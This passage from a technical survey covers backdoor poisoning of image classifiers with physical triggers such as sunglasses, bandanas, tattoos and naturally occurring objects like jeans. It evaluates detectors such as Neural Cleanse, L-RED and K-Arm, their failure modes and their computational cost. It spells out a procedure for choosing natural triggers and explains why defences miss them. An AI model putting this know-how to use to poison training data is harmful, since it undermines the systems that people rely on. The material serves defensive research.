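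An attacker can prepare the training data without photographing anyone wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues also pasted pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana into clean photographs and trained networks on those. People wearing the real objects set off these backdoors about as often as pasted copies did. A network attacked with a real object may therefore have been trained on pasted ones, so experiments with pasted triggers are also relevant to real-world attacks.

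### Four defences against worn objects

The team tested four defences against the attacks that used the six objects other than the earrings. Only Neural Cleanse inspects the trained network. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned pictures in the training data, and STRIP checks pictures as they arrive for classification.

| Object | Neural Cleanse: networks flagged | Spectral Signatures: pictures found | Activation Clustering: pictures found | STRIP: pictures found |
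|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Spectral Signatures found some of the poisoned pictures, but after the team removed them and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged more than half of the clean pictures.

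Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to the defenses' assumption that pictures with a trigger excite different internal units from clean ones. In one network, they measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the units' responses to the two kinds of picture. They suggest that a real object, unlike an artificial pattern, resembles features the network already uses. STRIP instead fails because blending a second photograph over the first makes the object hard to see, so the object no longer controls the output.

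Neither explanation accounts for Neural Cleanse's failures, because it doesn't compare internal responses or blend pictures. The number of source classes can't be the cause either, because every volunteer was a source, as the method assumes. Trigger size might explain why it missed the bandana and most of the sunglasses, but it also missed every network with a small tattoo. Testing whether photographing the objects caused these failures would require running Neural Cleanse on networks trained with pasted copies of the same objects, and the published comparison covers only the photographed ones.

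### Objects that are already in the pictures

An attacker may need neither a camera nor an image editor. TrojAI's semantic backdoors relied on objects that happened to be in the training photographs, such as a red car. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, automated the search for such objects in public image collections. They wanted to give researchers photographed triggers without a new round of photography, but an attacker who can change labels could use the same procedure:

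1. Take a collection whose labels name all the objects in each picture. Draw a graph with one point per kind of object, and link two points if the objects appear together, with the number of shared pictures as the weight of the link.
2. Look for a trigger among the most central points, the objects that appear with many others.
3. Among the objects linked to this trigger, choose a large group whose members rarely appear together.
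4. Train on this group. Pictures without the trigger keep their labels, and pictures with it get the target label.

One measure of centrality that worked consistently was betweenness. For an object i it is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

where σ_jk is the number of shortest paths through the graph from j to k, and σ_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through i. Jeans score highly in Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. They appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses, which seldom appear with each other.

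The third step keeps the network from learning the wrong association. If umbrellas and scarves often shared a picture, the network might connect the umbrella, instead of the jeans, with the target label. On Open Images, networks trained without this step had a clean accuracy of 58% and an attack success rate of 63%. Networks trained with it had 72% and 68%. Clean networks reached 79%, so the attack lowered clean accuracy by seven points and failed on about a third of the pictures. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and worked on 58% of the pictures. These attacks are much weaker than those with worn or pasted objects, and a user who knew the normal accuracy might notice the drop.

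Wenger and colleagues tested the same four defences on six sets of triggers and classes, with jeans, wheels, chairs, doormats and chain-link fences as triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged the right target class in 16% of the networks, close to its average for the worn objects. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only 4% on average. Activation Clustering found about 10% and STRIP 4%.

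### Newer defences and other tasks

All four defences date from 2018 or 2019, so their failures do not show that current detectors would also fail. However, most later tests with photographed objects examine something other than a finished classifier. For *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) collected 21,238 face pictures of ten volunteers, with and without accessories. In their main attacks, the object never appears in the training data. The attacker adds faint noise to correctly labelled pictures of the target person, so that the network's internal features for these pictures resemble those for the source person wearing the object.

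They tried eight defences on one such attack, which had a success rate of 99.7%. Three of the four filters for training data left that rate unchanged. The fourth, Spectral Signatures, reduced it to zero but also removed about 20% of the clean pictures. Of the four defences that screen incoming pictures, three caught none of the pictures with the trigger. The other caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 65% of the pictures without the trigger. None of the eight inspects a finished network without the training data or a picture of the trigger.

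The choice of object affected the results as much as the defence did. With the most effective version of the attack and the stronger of two noise levels, sunglasses worked as a trigger in 85% to 100% of pictures, while a tennis ball photographed with a cat worked in at most 36%. Dao and colleagues think this is because sunglasses hide features the network needs, such as the eyes, while a ball leaves most of the cat visible.

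Large vision-language models can also screen pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) have five of these models vote on whether a face picture contains a trigger such as make-up or a hat. They report 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned pictures. The vote needs a picture with the trigger in it, so it can protect a system in use but cannot show beforehand that a network has no backdoor.

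Research on real-world triggers has spread to object detection. *ODSCAN* was an early backdoor detector for that task, and *CIS-BA* (2025) and *DETOUR* (2026) describe newer attacks. *DETOUR* compares attacks by whether they work at any location and from several viewing angles. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), physical triggers work under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that defences for classifiers assume one label per picture, so they do not transfer to object detectors. Success in one task is weak evidence of success in the other. There seem to be few or no tests of recent post-training detectors on classifiers with photographed triggers.

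### Searching a list of objects

Objects similar to a photographed trigger often set off the backdoor too, a weakness that a defender can use. In the 2020 experiments, Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers with 26 other accessories, such as scarves, hats and headbands. On the networks attacked with the bandana, more than half of these accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. On the networks attacked with sunglasses, the average was only 20%, because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean pictures. When the team left those three people out of the training data, 15 other pairs of sunglasses all worked every time. An attacker can reduce this problem by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects, but doing so did not eliminate it for the bandana.

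A defender could therefore try ordinary objects without knowing exactly which one the attacker used. The preprint *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a way to do this, which comes from a 2021 conference paper. In 2022, Wenger and colleagues knew of no other defence designed for physical triggers.

The simplest version would paste every object on a list onto clean faces at many positions and sizes, and count how many faces the network then assigns to the suspected target class t. Raj and colleagues shorten the work with a search over pixels:

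$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(t, f(x+v)) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v \rVert_1\big]$$

TV is total variation, which works like TABOR's scatter penalty and favours patterns with few edges. The last term keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole picture. The search uses 200 clean pictures and gives a rough pattern that moves faces to class t but need not look like any object. The defender then takes each object on the list in turn:

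1. Scale the object to one of several sizes.
2. Slide it over the rough pattern and find the position where the colours match best, measured by the sum of squared differences.
3. Paste it at that position on the clean faces and record the share that the network assigns to t, called the fooling rate.
4. Repeat this for the other sizes and keep the one with the highest fooling rate.

For example, if the rough pattern has a greenish band across the eyes, green sunglasses will match that band. The object with the highest fooling rate is the defender's best guess at the trigger.

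Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 attacked networks that recognise 1,283 people. Each network had its own trigger from a set of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, false moustaches and masks. A person could wear any of these, but they were blended into the training pictures digitally, so the results do not cover changes in light and angle. The defender's list had 50 accessories of the same kinds and similar colours as the triggers, but not the triggers themselves. A longer list added 101 unrelated objects.

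| Trigger and list | Method | Right kind and colour in the top five | Best object fools over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, 50 candidates | Guided search | 74% | 92% |
| One object, 50 candidates | Trying many positions | 56% | 82% |
| One object, 151 candidates | Guided search | 68% | 96% |
| One object, 151 candidates | Trying many positions | 38% | 84% |
| Two objects together | Guided search | 20% | 80% |
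| Two objects together | Trying many positions | 0% | 10% |

The search often found an object that worked as a trigger but was not the attacker's. This happened more often with the longer list, which makes sense, since each extra candidate is another chance of a match. The version without guidance probably scored lower because it tried only a limited number of positions and sizes, since it could hardly have done worse than the guided version if it had tried them all.

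Some of these networks respond only when two objects appear together, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. When one of the two was missing, the attack worked on just 1.2% of pictures. Testing every pair from a set of 50 objects would mean trying 1,225 pairs, each at many positions. Raj and colleagues instead divide the pixels of the rough pattern into regions by position and colour, with one region for each expected object. They test every candidate in one region while leaving the rough pattern in place in the others. Two regions then need only 100 candidate tests, but the defender has to say in advance how many objects to look for. The recovered pairs had an average fooling rate of 88.6%, although the search named the right objects in only two of ten attacks.

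### From a suspicious object to a verdict

To decide whether a network has a backdoor, the defender repeats the search for every class and flags the network if any object's fooling rate is above a threshold. On ten attacked and ten clean networks, the ROC-AUC was 0.817. With the threshold at 0.8, the method flagged 94% of the attacked networks and 50% of the clean ones. If one network in ten had a backdoor, fewer than one in five flagged networks would have one.

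Raj and colleagues interpret the alarms on clean networks as a sign of inadvertent backdoors. They may be right, and a user would want to know if a certain hat makes the network identify strangers as one particular person, even if nobody poisoned the data. But 50 objects and 1,283 classes make more than 64,000 combinations to try, so it is less surprising that half the clean networks failed. The comparison is also flawed because the clean networks had a layer that differed in size from the original design.

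The results also depend on a well-chosen list. Every attack used a kind of accessory on the list, and no experiment tested what happens when that kind is missing. The longer list was used only to test whether irrelevant objects interfere. The dot stickers, tape and tattoos from the 2020 experiments belong to none of the five kinds. Raj and colleagues argue that few objects would go unnoticed on a face, which is reasonable for face recognition. For everyday photographs, where a doormat or a wheel can be the trigger, a complete list is hard to imagine.

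A search over pixels needs no list of candidate objects and can in principle find any trigger, but it can also find noise that no object could produce. Restricting the search to listed objects rules out such noise but still produces false alarms, perhaps because a mask or a hat covers so much of a face that even a clean network can't classify it reliably. A list also gives the defender a named object, which can be tested in a way that a patch of coloured pixels can't. For example, the defender can buy green sunglasses, photograph people wearing them in different light, and see whether the network still gives the wrong answer.

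The list could also include several views of each object to account for changes in its appearance. An image generator like the one Wang, Chen and colleagues use for their attack could add each candidate object to the defender's clean pictures. This would take more computation but would test the object in conditions closer to those of a real attack.

When a trigger works for only one person, neither kind of search will find much if it averages over everyone's faces. Dao and colleagues consider a one-person trigger more realistic for worn objects, because if the trigger worked for anyone, other people wearing the same sunglasses might set off the backdoor by accident and report it.

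## The cost of searching every source-target pair

If a trigger works for only one person, the defender has to search that person's pictures separately. A defender who knows neither the source class nor the target class has to repeat the search for every class pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes.

### Counting gradient evaluations

Searches like these spend most of their time on one operation. The defender passes a picture through the network, then works backwards through the layers to compute how each pixel affects the score of the target class. This is one gradient evaluation. For the patch detector, which looks for a high MAMF on small squares, the total number is

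$$C = K(K-1) \times L \times N \times T$$

Searching every source-target pair takes K(K−1) × L × N × T gradient evaluations, where K is the number of classes, L the number of square widths, N the number of clean pictures per class, and T the number of passes through those pictures. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and therefore 90 pairs. Xiang and colleagues used five widths, 200 pictures per class and 100 passes, so their search takes 90 × 5 × 200 × 100 = 9 million evaluations.

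Their settings for the other data sets give the figures below. The last column is the number of training pictures multiplied by the number of training passes. The last row is hypothetical and applies the CIFAR-100 settings to 1,000 classes.

| Data set | Class pairs | Widths | Pictures per class | Evaluations to search | Evaluations to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 30 | 9 | 30 | 0.8 million | 0.1 million |
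| PubFig | 1,056 | 7 | 9 | 6.7 million | 0.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 5 | 200 | 9 million | 10 million |
| SVHN | 90 | 5 | 200 | 9 million | 5.9 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,900 | 5 | 50 | 248 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 classes | 999,000 | 5 | 50 | 25 billion | – |

Searching the CIFAR-10 network takes almost as much computation as training it, and searching the CIFAR-100 network takes about 25 times as much. For the pets and PubFig, the team started from pretrained networks, so the last column includes only the additional training.

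By these figures, a defender with enough computing power for the CIFAR-100 search could train the classifier many times over. This is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that the defender lacks the computing power to train a new network. The comparison slightly overstates how much computation the search takes relative to training, because training also has to compute how each weight affects the output. The defender would also still be short of clean pictures.

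The number of passes is the easiest factor to reduce. Xiang and colleagues note that fewer than 100 passes were enough for decent convergence in all their experiments, but they don't give the exact number. If 20 were enough, the CIFAR-100 search would take about 50 million evaluations, still five times as many as training.

The defender can also try fewer widths. In a picture 256 pixels wide, the detector's range of relative widths covers 36 whole-pixel values, and the team tried only seven. Using fewer pictures is riskier, because the MAMF of a clean network rises towards 1 when there are ten or fewer per class. None of these savings changes how quickly the number of pairs grows, so going from 100 classes to 1,000 multiplies the computation by about 101, whatever the other settings are.

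### From evaluations to hours

We can roughly estimate how long the patch search would take from training speed. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for their method of cleaning training data. This took 3,060 seconds on a machine with two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, or about 1,600 pictures per second. At this speed, the patch search would take about an hour and a half for CIFAR-10, 42 hours for CIFAR-100, and almost six months for 1,000 classes.

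The last two estimates are probably too low, because the attacked CIFAR-100 network was a deeper ResNet-34 and networks with 1,000 classes usually take much larger images. But the searches are independent, so a defender with a hundred such machines could finish the six months of work in about two days.

A search for imperceptible triggers, used to clean training data, took 2,775 seconds on average over 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, about nine tenths of the time needed for training on the same machine. Each step uses a random batch of 256 pictures from each of the two classes, so a larger data set does not make a step slower. But more classes mean more pairs to search, which Xiang and colleagues call the bottleneck of their method and a limitation of most detectors based on trigger inversion.

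The pairwise search in the companion paper on post-training detection took 698 seconds on a Tesla M60 card in 2020, or about 7.8 seconds per pair. At that rate, searching the 9,900 pairs of CIFAR-100 would take 21 hours. The group later reported that this method needs several days for CIFAR-100, so the time per pair must also have risen, possibly because of a larger network or slower convergence.

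The largest pairwise searches in these papers covered 100 classes. It is unclear whether anyone has run a full pairwise search with 1,000, which would have 101 times as many pairs. If "several days" means three, that search would take about ten months on the same hardware. Newer cards are faster than the two used here, but a tenfold speedup offsets only about a threefold increase in the number of classes.

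### Why a search by target class is not K times cheaper

For K classes, Neural Cleanse runs K searches, one per target class, while searching every source-target pair takes K(K−1). But each Neural Cleanse search uses the pictures of all the other classes, K−1 times as many as a search of a single pair, so running fewer searches doesn't necessarily reduce the computation by the same factor.

For CIFAR-10 with 100 pictures per class, the pairwise method runs 90 searches with 100 pictures each, and Neural Cleanse runs ten searches with 900 pictures each. Both need 9,000 gradient evaluations to advance every search by one step. Xiang and colleagues give the total for either method as

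$$2 \times N \times T \times K(K-1)$$

where T is now the number of steps until enough pictures change class. They count two backward computations per picture and step, while the formula for the patch detector counts one. The factor is the same for both methods, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The two methods therefore require equal computation only if they need the same number of steps. In a test on 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with four-pixel triggers, the pairwise search took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, or 31% longer.

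Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of causing many classes to be misclassified with one pattern. A pattern that makes the classifier label cars as trucks can rely on features the two classes share, but one that must also work on frogs, horses and ships has to overcome the features of all of them, which usually takes more steps. A backdoor with only one source class helps little, because its trigger may have no effect on the other eight classes.

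Some of the Neural Cleanse searches never moved the required share of pictures to the target class and stopped only when the mask reached a preset limit. Such failed searches can be among the slowest because they continue to the limit. The pairwise searches all succeeded before reaching their limit.

The 31% figure doesn't isolate the effect of pooling the classes on running time, because Neural Cleanse also searches for a mask and the pairwise method doesn't. The running times also cover only attacks with a single source class, which is the hardest case for a pooled search. With nine source classes, the trigger would work on every picture in the pool, and Neural Cleanse might finish sooner.

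In the experiments with object triggers, Neural Cleanse needed less computation than the patch detector. It made 200 passes through 100 pictures per class, which comes to 1.8 million gradient evaluations for CIFAR-10, a fifth of the patch detector's 9 million. The whole difference arises because the patch detector tries five widths in turn, while Neural Cleanse finds the size of the mask during the search. The 1.8 million excludes tuning the penalty λ, which requires running the search again for every new value.

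A search by target class saves much more if the defender limits the number of pictures. With a pool of M pictures for each target, the cost per step is K × M, so the saving over the pairwise method is

$$\frac{K(K-1)N}{KM} = \frac{(K-1)N}{M}$$

If the pool has as many pictures as the set for a single class, M equals N and the saving is K−1, so the common claim is nearly right in this case. But with 1,000 classes and a pool of 50 pictures, at least 949 of the 999 possible source classes have no picture in the pool. If the backdoor has only one source class, the pool probably has no pictures from that class.

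The pool needs at least K−1 pictures to include every class, so the saving is at most N and the cost again grows with the square of the number of classes. The defender could instead draw a new random sample at every step, so that all classes are included over time. Most samples would then contain no picture from the source class, and the search might need more steps to find its trigger.

### Fewer pictures, with a weight for each source class

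Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, describe a search by target class that needs very few pictures and doesn't assume that every class is a source. For each target class t, it looks for a small added pattern v and a set of weights w, one for each possible source class:

$$\min_{v,\,w}\ \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \ne t} w_s\, q_{st}(v) \ge \pi, \qquad \sum_{s \ne t} w_s = 1, \quad w_s \ge 0$$

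Here q_st(v) is the share of pictures from class s that the network assigns to t after the defender has added v. With equal weights, this is a pooled search like that of Neural Cleanse. With all the weight on one class, it is a search of a single pair. The defender starts with equal weights and lets the search shift them:

1. Move v a small step in the direction that raises the weighted average of the log-probabilities for class t.
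2. Compute the share q_st for every possible source class, and their weighted average Q.
3. If Q has reached π, stop and record the norm of v.
4. Otherwise, set the temperature τ to −log Q and give each class a new weight proportional to exp(q_st/τ).

The temperature τ controls how much more weight the leading classes get. Suppose v moves 80% of the pictures of one class and 20% of another. When Q is 0.3, τ is about 1.2, and the first class gets about 1.6 times the weight of the second. When Q is 0.85, τ is about 0.16, and the first class gets 40 times the weight.

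This gradual change matters because the class that leads early may be the wrong one. If the defender gave that class all the weight at once, every later step would use only its pictures, and the search would end with a large pattern for a pair that has no backdoor.

After the last search, the defender tests the K norms much as in the pairwise method, but excludes only the largest reciprocal from the curve fit.

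The team tested the method on 60 attacked CIFAR-10 networks and ten clean ones. The triggers were a faint pattern over the whole picture and a change to one colour value in a 2 by 2 pixel square, and each attack had one, three or nine source classes. The searches ran on an RTX 2080 Ti. The times in the table are averages over the 70 networks.

| Search | Pictures per class | Attacks detected, of 60 | Clean networks passed, of 10 | Time |
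|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class pair | 8 | 29 | 7 | 482 s |
| By target, equal weights | 8 | 37 | 10 | similar to L-RED |
| L-RED | 8 | 60 | 10 | 556 s |
| L-RED | 2 | 56 | 9 | 155 s |

With eight pictures per class, L-RED was slightly slower than searching every pair, as expected from the formula. Using two pictures per class reduced its time to about a third of the pairwise search's. Equal weights were enough to find all 20 attacks with nine source classes but only four of the 20 attacks with one source class. L-RED found all 20 single-source attacks with eight pictures per class and 18 with two.

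The pairwise search did unusually badly in this test, finding only two of the ten small-square attacks with one source class. In the companion paper, it detected more than 80% of four-pixel attacks with ten pictures per class. The networks and triggers differed, so the results don't conflict, but the accuracy gap in the table may be larger than a defender would see elsewhere.

For CIFAR-100, L-RED used one picture per class and took less than three hours, compared with several days for the pairwise method. That is at least 24 times faster if "several" means three or more. Most of the speedup probably comes from using fewer pictures. L-RED still processes 99 pictures for each of 100 targets, or 9,900 per step, which is as many as a pairwise search with one picture per class. Its computation therefore grows with the square of the number of classes.

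The pairwise method can't use just one picture per class, because even in a clean network a faint pattern can change the label of a single picture. L-RED avoids this problem when the weight is spread over pictures from several source classes. The CIFAR-100 attack had 15 source classes and a similar test on road signs had 12, both with one picture per class. With a single source class and one picture, the weights could concentrate on whichever picture is easiest to change, and clean classes would look as suspicious as the attacked one. The tests with one source class always used at least two pictures.

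L-RED also gives the defender less information. It identifies the target class but not the source classes, although the weights hint at them. In the ten attacks that used the small square and one source class, the true source had by far the largest average weight, with some weight on two classes that suffered collateral damage. The defender also has only K norms to compare, so with ten classes the Gamma curve is fitted to nine values instead of 81. Xiang and colleagues had criticised Neural Cleanse for the same weakness.

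All the triggers in these tests were imperceptible. For visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues propose searching for a picture and a mask while minimising the sum of the mask's values, with the same weights for the source classes, but they leave this to future work.

A detector could also combine the weights with the patch detector's squares. With two pictures per class, this would reduce the CIFAR-100 search from 248 million evaluations to about 10 million. But using so few pictures would raise the MAMF of clean networks, and weights that favour the easiest classes could raise it further.

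### Stopping unpromising searches early

A search that starts from zero reaches a small pattern sooner than a large one. With the stronger chessboard trigger, the attacked pair's pattern had about a twelfth of the norm of the other pairs' patterns. If every step has the same length, the attacked pair therefore needs roughly a twelfth as many steps, and the defender spends most of the time on pairs without a backdoor.

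Neural Cleanse has a shortcut that uses these early differences. It runs every search briefly, ranks the classes by their provisional results, and finishes the search for only the most promising ones. Suppose a network has 100 classes and a full search takes 1,000 steps per class. Running 50 steps for every class takes 5,000 steps, and running the remaining 950 for the ten most promising classes takes 9,500. The total is 14,500 steps instead of 100,000.

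The true target may not be among the ten. When the backdoor has only one source class, a pooled search has to move the pictures of all the other classes too, so the target may not stand out after 50 steps, or at all. Ranking class pairs instead of target classes avoids this problem, but the short first round then has to cover all 9,900 pairs.

The final test also needs results from clean classes, because Neural Cleanse compares each mask's size with the median. The classes kept after the ranking all had small masks early on, so they aren't a fair sample of the clean ones. The other classes have unfinished masks, which aren't directly comparable with finished ones.

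*K-Arm* (Shen et al., 2021) treats the order of the searches as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying out different slot machines and using the best one found so far. Each candidate search is a machine, and each play is a short stretch of optimisation. The defender usually continues the search that looks most promising but sometimes picks another, so a class that starts slowly can still catch up.

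A bandit scheduler can return to a candidate it set aside earlier, which a fixed ranking can't do. But the scheduler needs a good measure of progress, still spends some work on poor candidates, and has to try every candidate at least once. If the candidates are class pairs, 1,000 classes require 999,000 first trials. A bandit method therefore reduces the work per pair, but the number of pairs still grows with the number of classes.

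Both shortcuts change only the order and length of the searches, so neither depends on the trigger being faint. Neural Cleanse was built for visible patches, but it ran for the full 200 passes in the comparison on the nine object triggers, so that comparison does not test early ranking on objects.

The patch detector suits early stopping because its threshold is fixed and doesn't depend on results from other pairs. A defender could, for example, search only the largest square for every pair, then try the other four widths on the pairs that exceed the threshold. If 5% of the pairs in CIFAR-100 exceeded it, the search would take about 59 million evaluations instead of 248 million.

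This should miss few attacks. The MAMF normally rises with the size of the square, so a pair that fails on the largest square is unlikely to have a high average. There may be exceptions, because a larger square also hides more of the picture and could cover something that helps the misclassification.

The defender could also stop the whole search as soon as one pair has a high enough average. That speeds up the search of an attacked network but not of a clean one, because the defender can clear a network only after checking every pair.

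### One pool of unlabelled pictures

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also runs one search per target class, but over unlabelled pictures. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, so its users can add a class by writing a description instead of collecting labelled pictures. The defender doesn't have to supply a fixed number of pictures for each class, so the pool of unlabelled pictures can stay the same size as the number of classes grows.

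The search then takes K × M × T gradient evaluations, a number that grows in proportion to K. With 1,000 classes, a pool of 1,000 pictures and 100 passes, it would take 100 million. A pairwise search with 50 pictures per class and the same number of passes would take 5 billion, even with only one width.

The drawback is that the defender does not know which source classes the pool contains. A pool of 1,000 pictures might include one picture of the attacker's source class, or none, and a backdoor that works only on that class would then have almost no effect on the average. The method is better suited to triggers that work on most classes.

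*CLIP-Inspector* also limits the trigger to an imperceptible size, so its search can't produce a solid tennis ball. Without the limit, the search could find larger patterns, but some of them would change the output of a clean network too. The defender would then need another way, such as a small mask or a small square, to tell an object trigger from an ordinary pattern, and would have to test it again on pooled pictures.

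## When the number of source classes is unknown

A search over pooled pictures suits triggers that work on most classes, but the defender does not know whether this trigger does. The attacker picks a target class and then any non-empty group of the other K−1 classes as sources. The number of possible choices is

$$K\,(2^{K-1}-1)$$

Six pet breeds give 186 possible combinations of a target class and a group of source classes, ten classes give 5,110, and a hundred give about 6 × 10³¹. The same networks have only 30, 90 and 9,900 pairs of one source and one target. Nobody can search every group separately in a large network, so every detector needs a shortcut. For each target, Neural Cleanse tries only the group of all other classes, while the pairwise detectors try each source class on its own.

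### How many classes an object suits

An attacker who wants the trigger to look natural will probably choose few source classes, because the trigger has to suit the scenes in their images. A bird, for example, needs a sky. When Xiang and colleagues built object attacks with nine source classes, they had to accept triggers that looked out of place. They pasted a rainbow into pictures of frogs, dogs and cats, most of which had no sky.

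Some objects suit every class, such as sunglasses on faces or stickers on road signs. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments with worn objects, every volunteer was a source class. The assumption that all classes are sources therefore fits face recognition much better than it fits everyday photographs.

Xiang and colleagues also argue that many source classes would require many poisoned pictures, which someone inspecting the training data might notice. Their later experiments for *L-RED*, the search that gives each source class its own weight, cast doubt on this. For a faint pattern, the team used 150 poisoned pictures from one class, 50 from each of three classes, or 15 from each of nine. The attack success rates were 92.1%, 94.1% and 96.6%, respectively. An attacker can therefore add source classes without using more poisoned pictures. Collecting pictures from every class might still be a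 burden when there are 1,000 classes.

### How far one trigger moves a pool of pictures

Suppose the defender pools equal numbers of pictures from the nine possible source classes of a ten-class network. A trigger that works on m of those classes and has no effect on the rest moves at most m/9 of the pool to the target class. The search stops only when a set share of the pool has moved. If that share is 80%, m must be at least 7.2, so the trigger must work on at least eight classes. A share of 50% requires at least five classes, and the 99% that Neural Cleanse normally uses requires all nine.

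With fewer source classes, the search has to move the remaining pictures as it would in a clean network, so the final mask will probably be about as large as a clean one. The mask size then no longer reveals the backdoor.

The calculation changes if the trigger also affects classes that the attacker did not choose. Let a be its average success rate on the m source classes and c its average rate on the others. The share of the pool that moves is then

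$$\frac{m\,a + (K-1-m)\,c}{K-1}$$

When a is 97%, c must reach about 78% for the trigger alone to move 80% of the pool if there is one source class, or 59% if there are five.

### One source class against nine

Xiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 CIFAR-10 networks in four groups of 25. Two groups had cars as the only source class, one with four-pixel triggers and the other with a faint chessboard. The third group used the chessboard with all nine source classes, and the fourth was clean. The target class was always trucks. The defender had 100 clean images per class.

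The experiments included five versions of the pairwise search for small perturbations and four of Neural Cleanse. The Neural Cleanse versions differ in the penalty λ, the norm used to measure the mask, and the share of the pool that has to move, which is 80% except in the last row.

| Detector | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean networks flagged |
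|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, five versions | 92–100% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5 | 36% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5, L2 norm | 56% | 64% | 100% | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.0 | 40% | 28% | 100% | 24% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5, share of 50% | 36% | 16% | 88% | 4% |

The pairwise search also had to meet a stricter standard, because it had to identify a correct source class as well as the target class, while Neural Cleanse needed only the target.

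None of these triggers is an object, and Neural Cleanse was designed for visible patches. But the two chessboard groups isolate the effect of the number of source classes fairly well, because both use the same type and strength of trigger. Neural Cleanse detected at least 88% of the attacks with nine source classes, so it could handle a pattern it was not designed for. It detected between 16% and 64% of the attacks with one source class.

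Lowering the required share from 80% to 50% did not help with single-source attacks, as the calculation predicts, because a trigger that affects one class in nine is far below either share. A lower alarm threshold would not have helped either. For the default version of Neural Cleanse, the anomaly indices of the clean networks and the single-source chessboard networks overlapped so much that no threshold separated them.

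The calculation does not explain why Neural Cleanse detected any single-source attacks. Some detections may have been luck, especially in the version that also flagged 28% of the clean networks. But a detection counted only if Neural Cleanse also identified the right target out of ten classes, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the 64% detection rate.

### Collateral damage

The more likely explanation is collateral damage. In *L-RED*, Xiang and colleagues say a class suffers collateral damage when the trigger makes the network misclassify significantly more of that class's images as the target class than it would without the trigger.

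For each of the 50 single-source networks, the team added the network's trigger to 1,000 test pictures from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. This gave 200 misclassification rates for the four-pixel triggers and 200 for the chessboards. With the trigger added, many of the networks misclassified a large share of the pictures from at least some of these classes.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured the same effect with a visible trigger, a box pasted onto road signs from 43 classes. They used 200 poisoned pictures per source class and varied the number of source classes from one to ten. They also trained networks with more poisoned pictures, all from one class. The table gives the percentage of pictures from all classes that the network assigned to the target class once the box was added, averaged over five runs.

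| Poisoned pictures | Spread over | Moved to target | Moved if all came from one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 class | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 400 | 2 classes | 69.6% | 56.7% |
| 600 | 3 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% |
| 800 | 4 classes | 78.2% | not given |
| 1,000 | 5 classes | 83.1% | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 10 classes | 95.8% | 67.1% |

An attacker who poisoned a single class of road signs got a trigger that worked on more than half of all signs. Adding source classes spread the effect much more than adding pictures did.

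This weakens the m/9 rule as a guide to real attacks. If a trigger on road signs moved only images from the chosen classes, it would need 34 of the 42 possible source classes to move 80% of a pool, but with collateral damage, five were enough. However, none of these networks reached the 99% that Neural Cleanse normally requires, so the pooled search would still have had to add something to the trigger.

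*L-RED* reports a similarly surprising result. A pooled search with equal weights and a required share of 90% found eight of ten faint-pattern attacks with three source classes, and five of ten small-square attacks. A trigger that affected only those three classes would have left two thirds of the pool in place, so the search would have had to move 85% of those remaining images by other means. Collateral damage probably accounts for some of that movement.

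Researchers have given two explanations for collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues first attributed it to the resemblance between some classes and the source class. In ten of the networks for *L-RED*, which had aeroplanes as the source and cars as the target, they found more collateral damage to birds and ships than to the other classes. This fits their explanation, because photographs of aeroplanes, birds and ships often have a large area of sky or water.

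They later suggested that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. Tang and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they pasted the box onto random pictures that belonged to none of the 43 classes. The networks assigned at least 98.7% of these pictures to the target, even when all the poisoned training pictures came from one class. But the box worked on only 54.6% of real road signs, which suggests that a sign's own features can outweigh it. Perhaps they do so less often when the sign resembles the source class, in which case both explanations are partly right.

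Collateral damage varies between attacks. Neural Cleanse missed seven of the nine single-source object attacks by Xiang and colleagues, so a defender cannot rely on collateral damage to compensate for a wrong assumption about the sources.

### Triggers tied to their source classes

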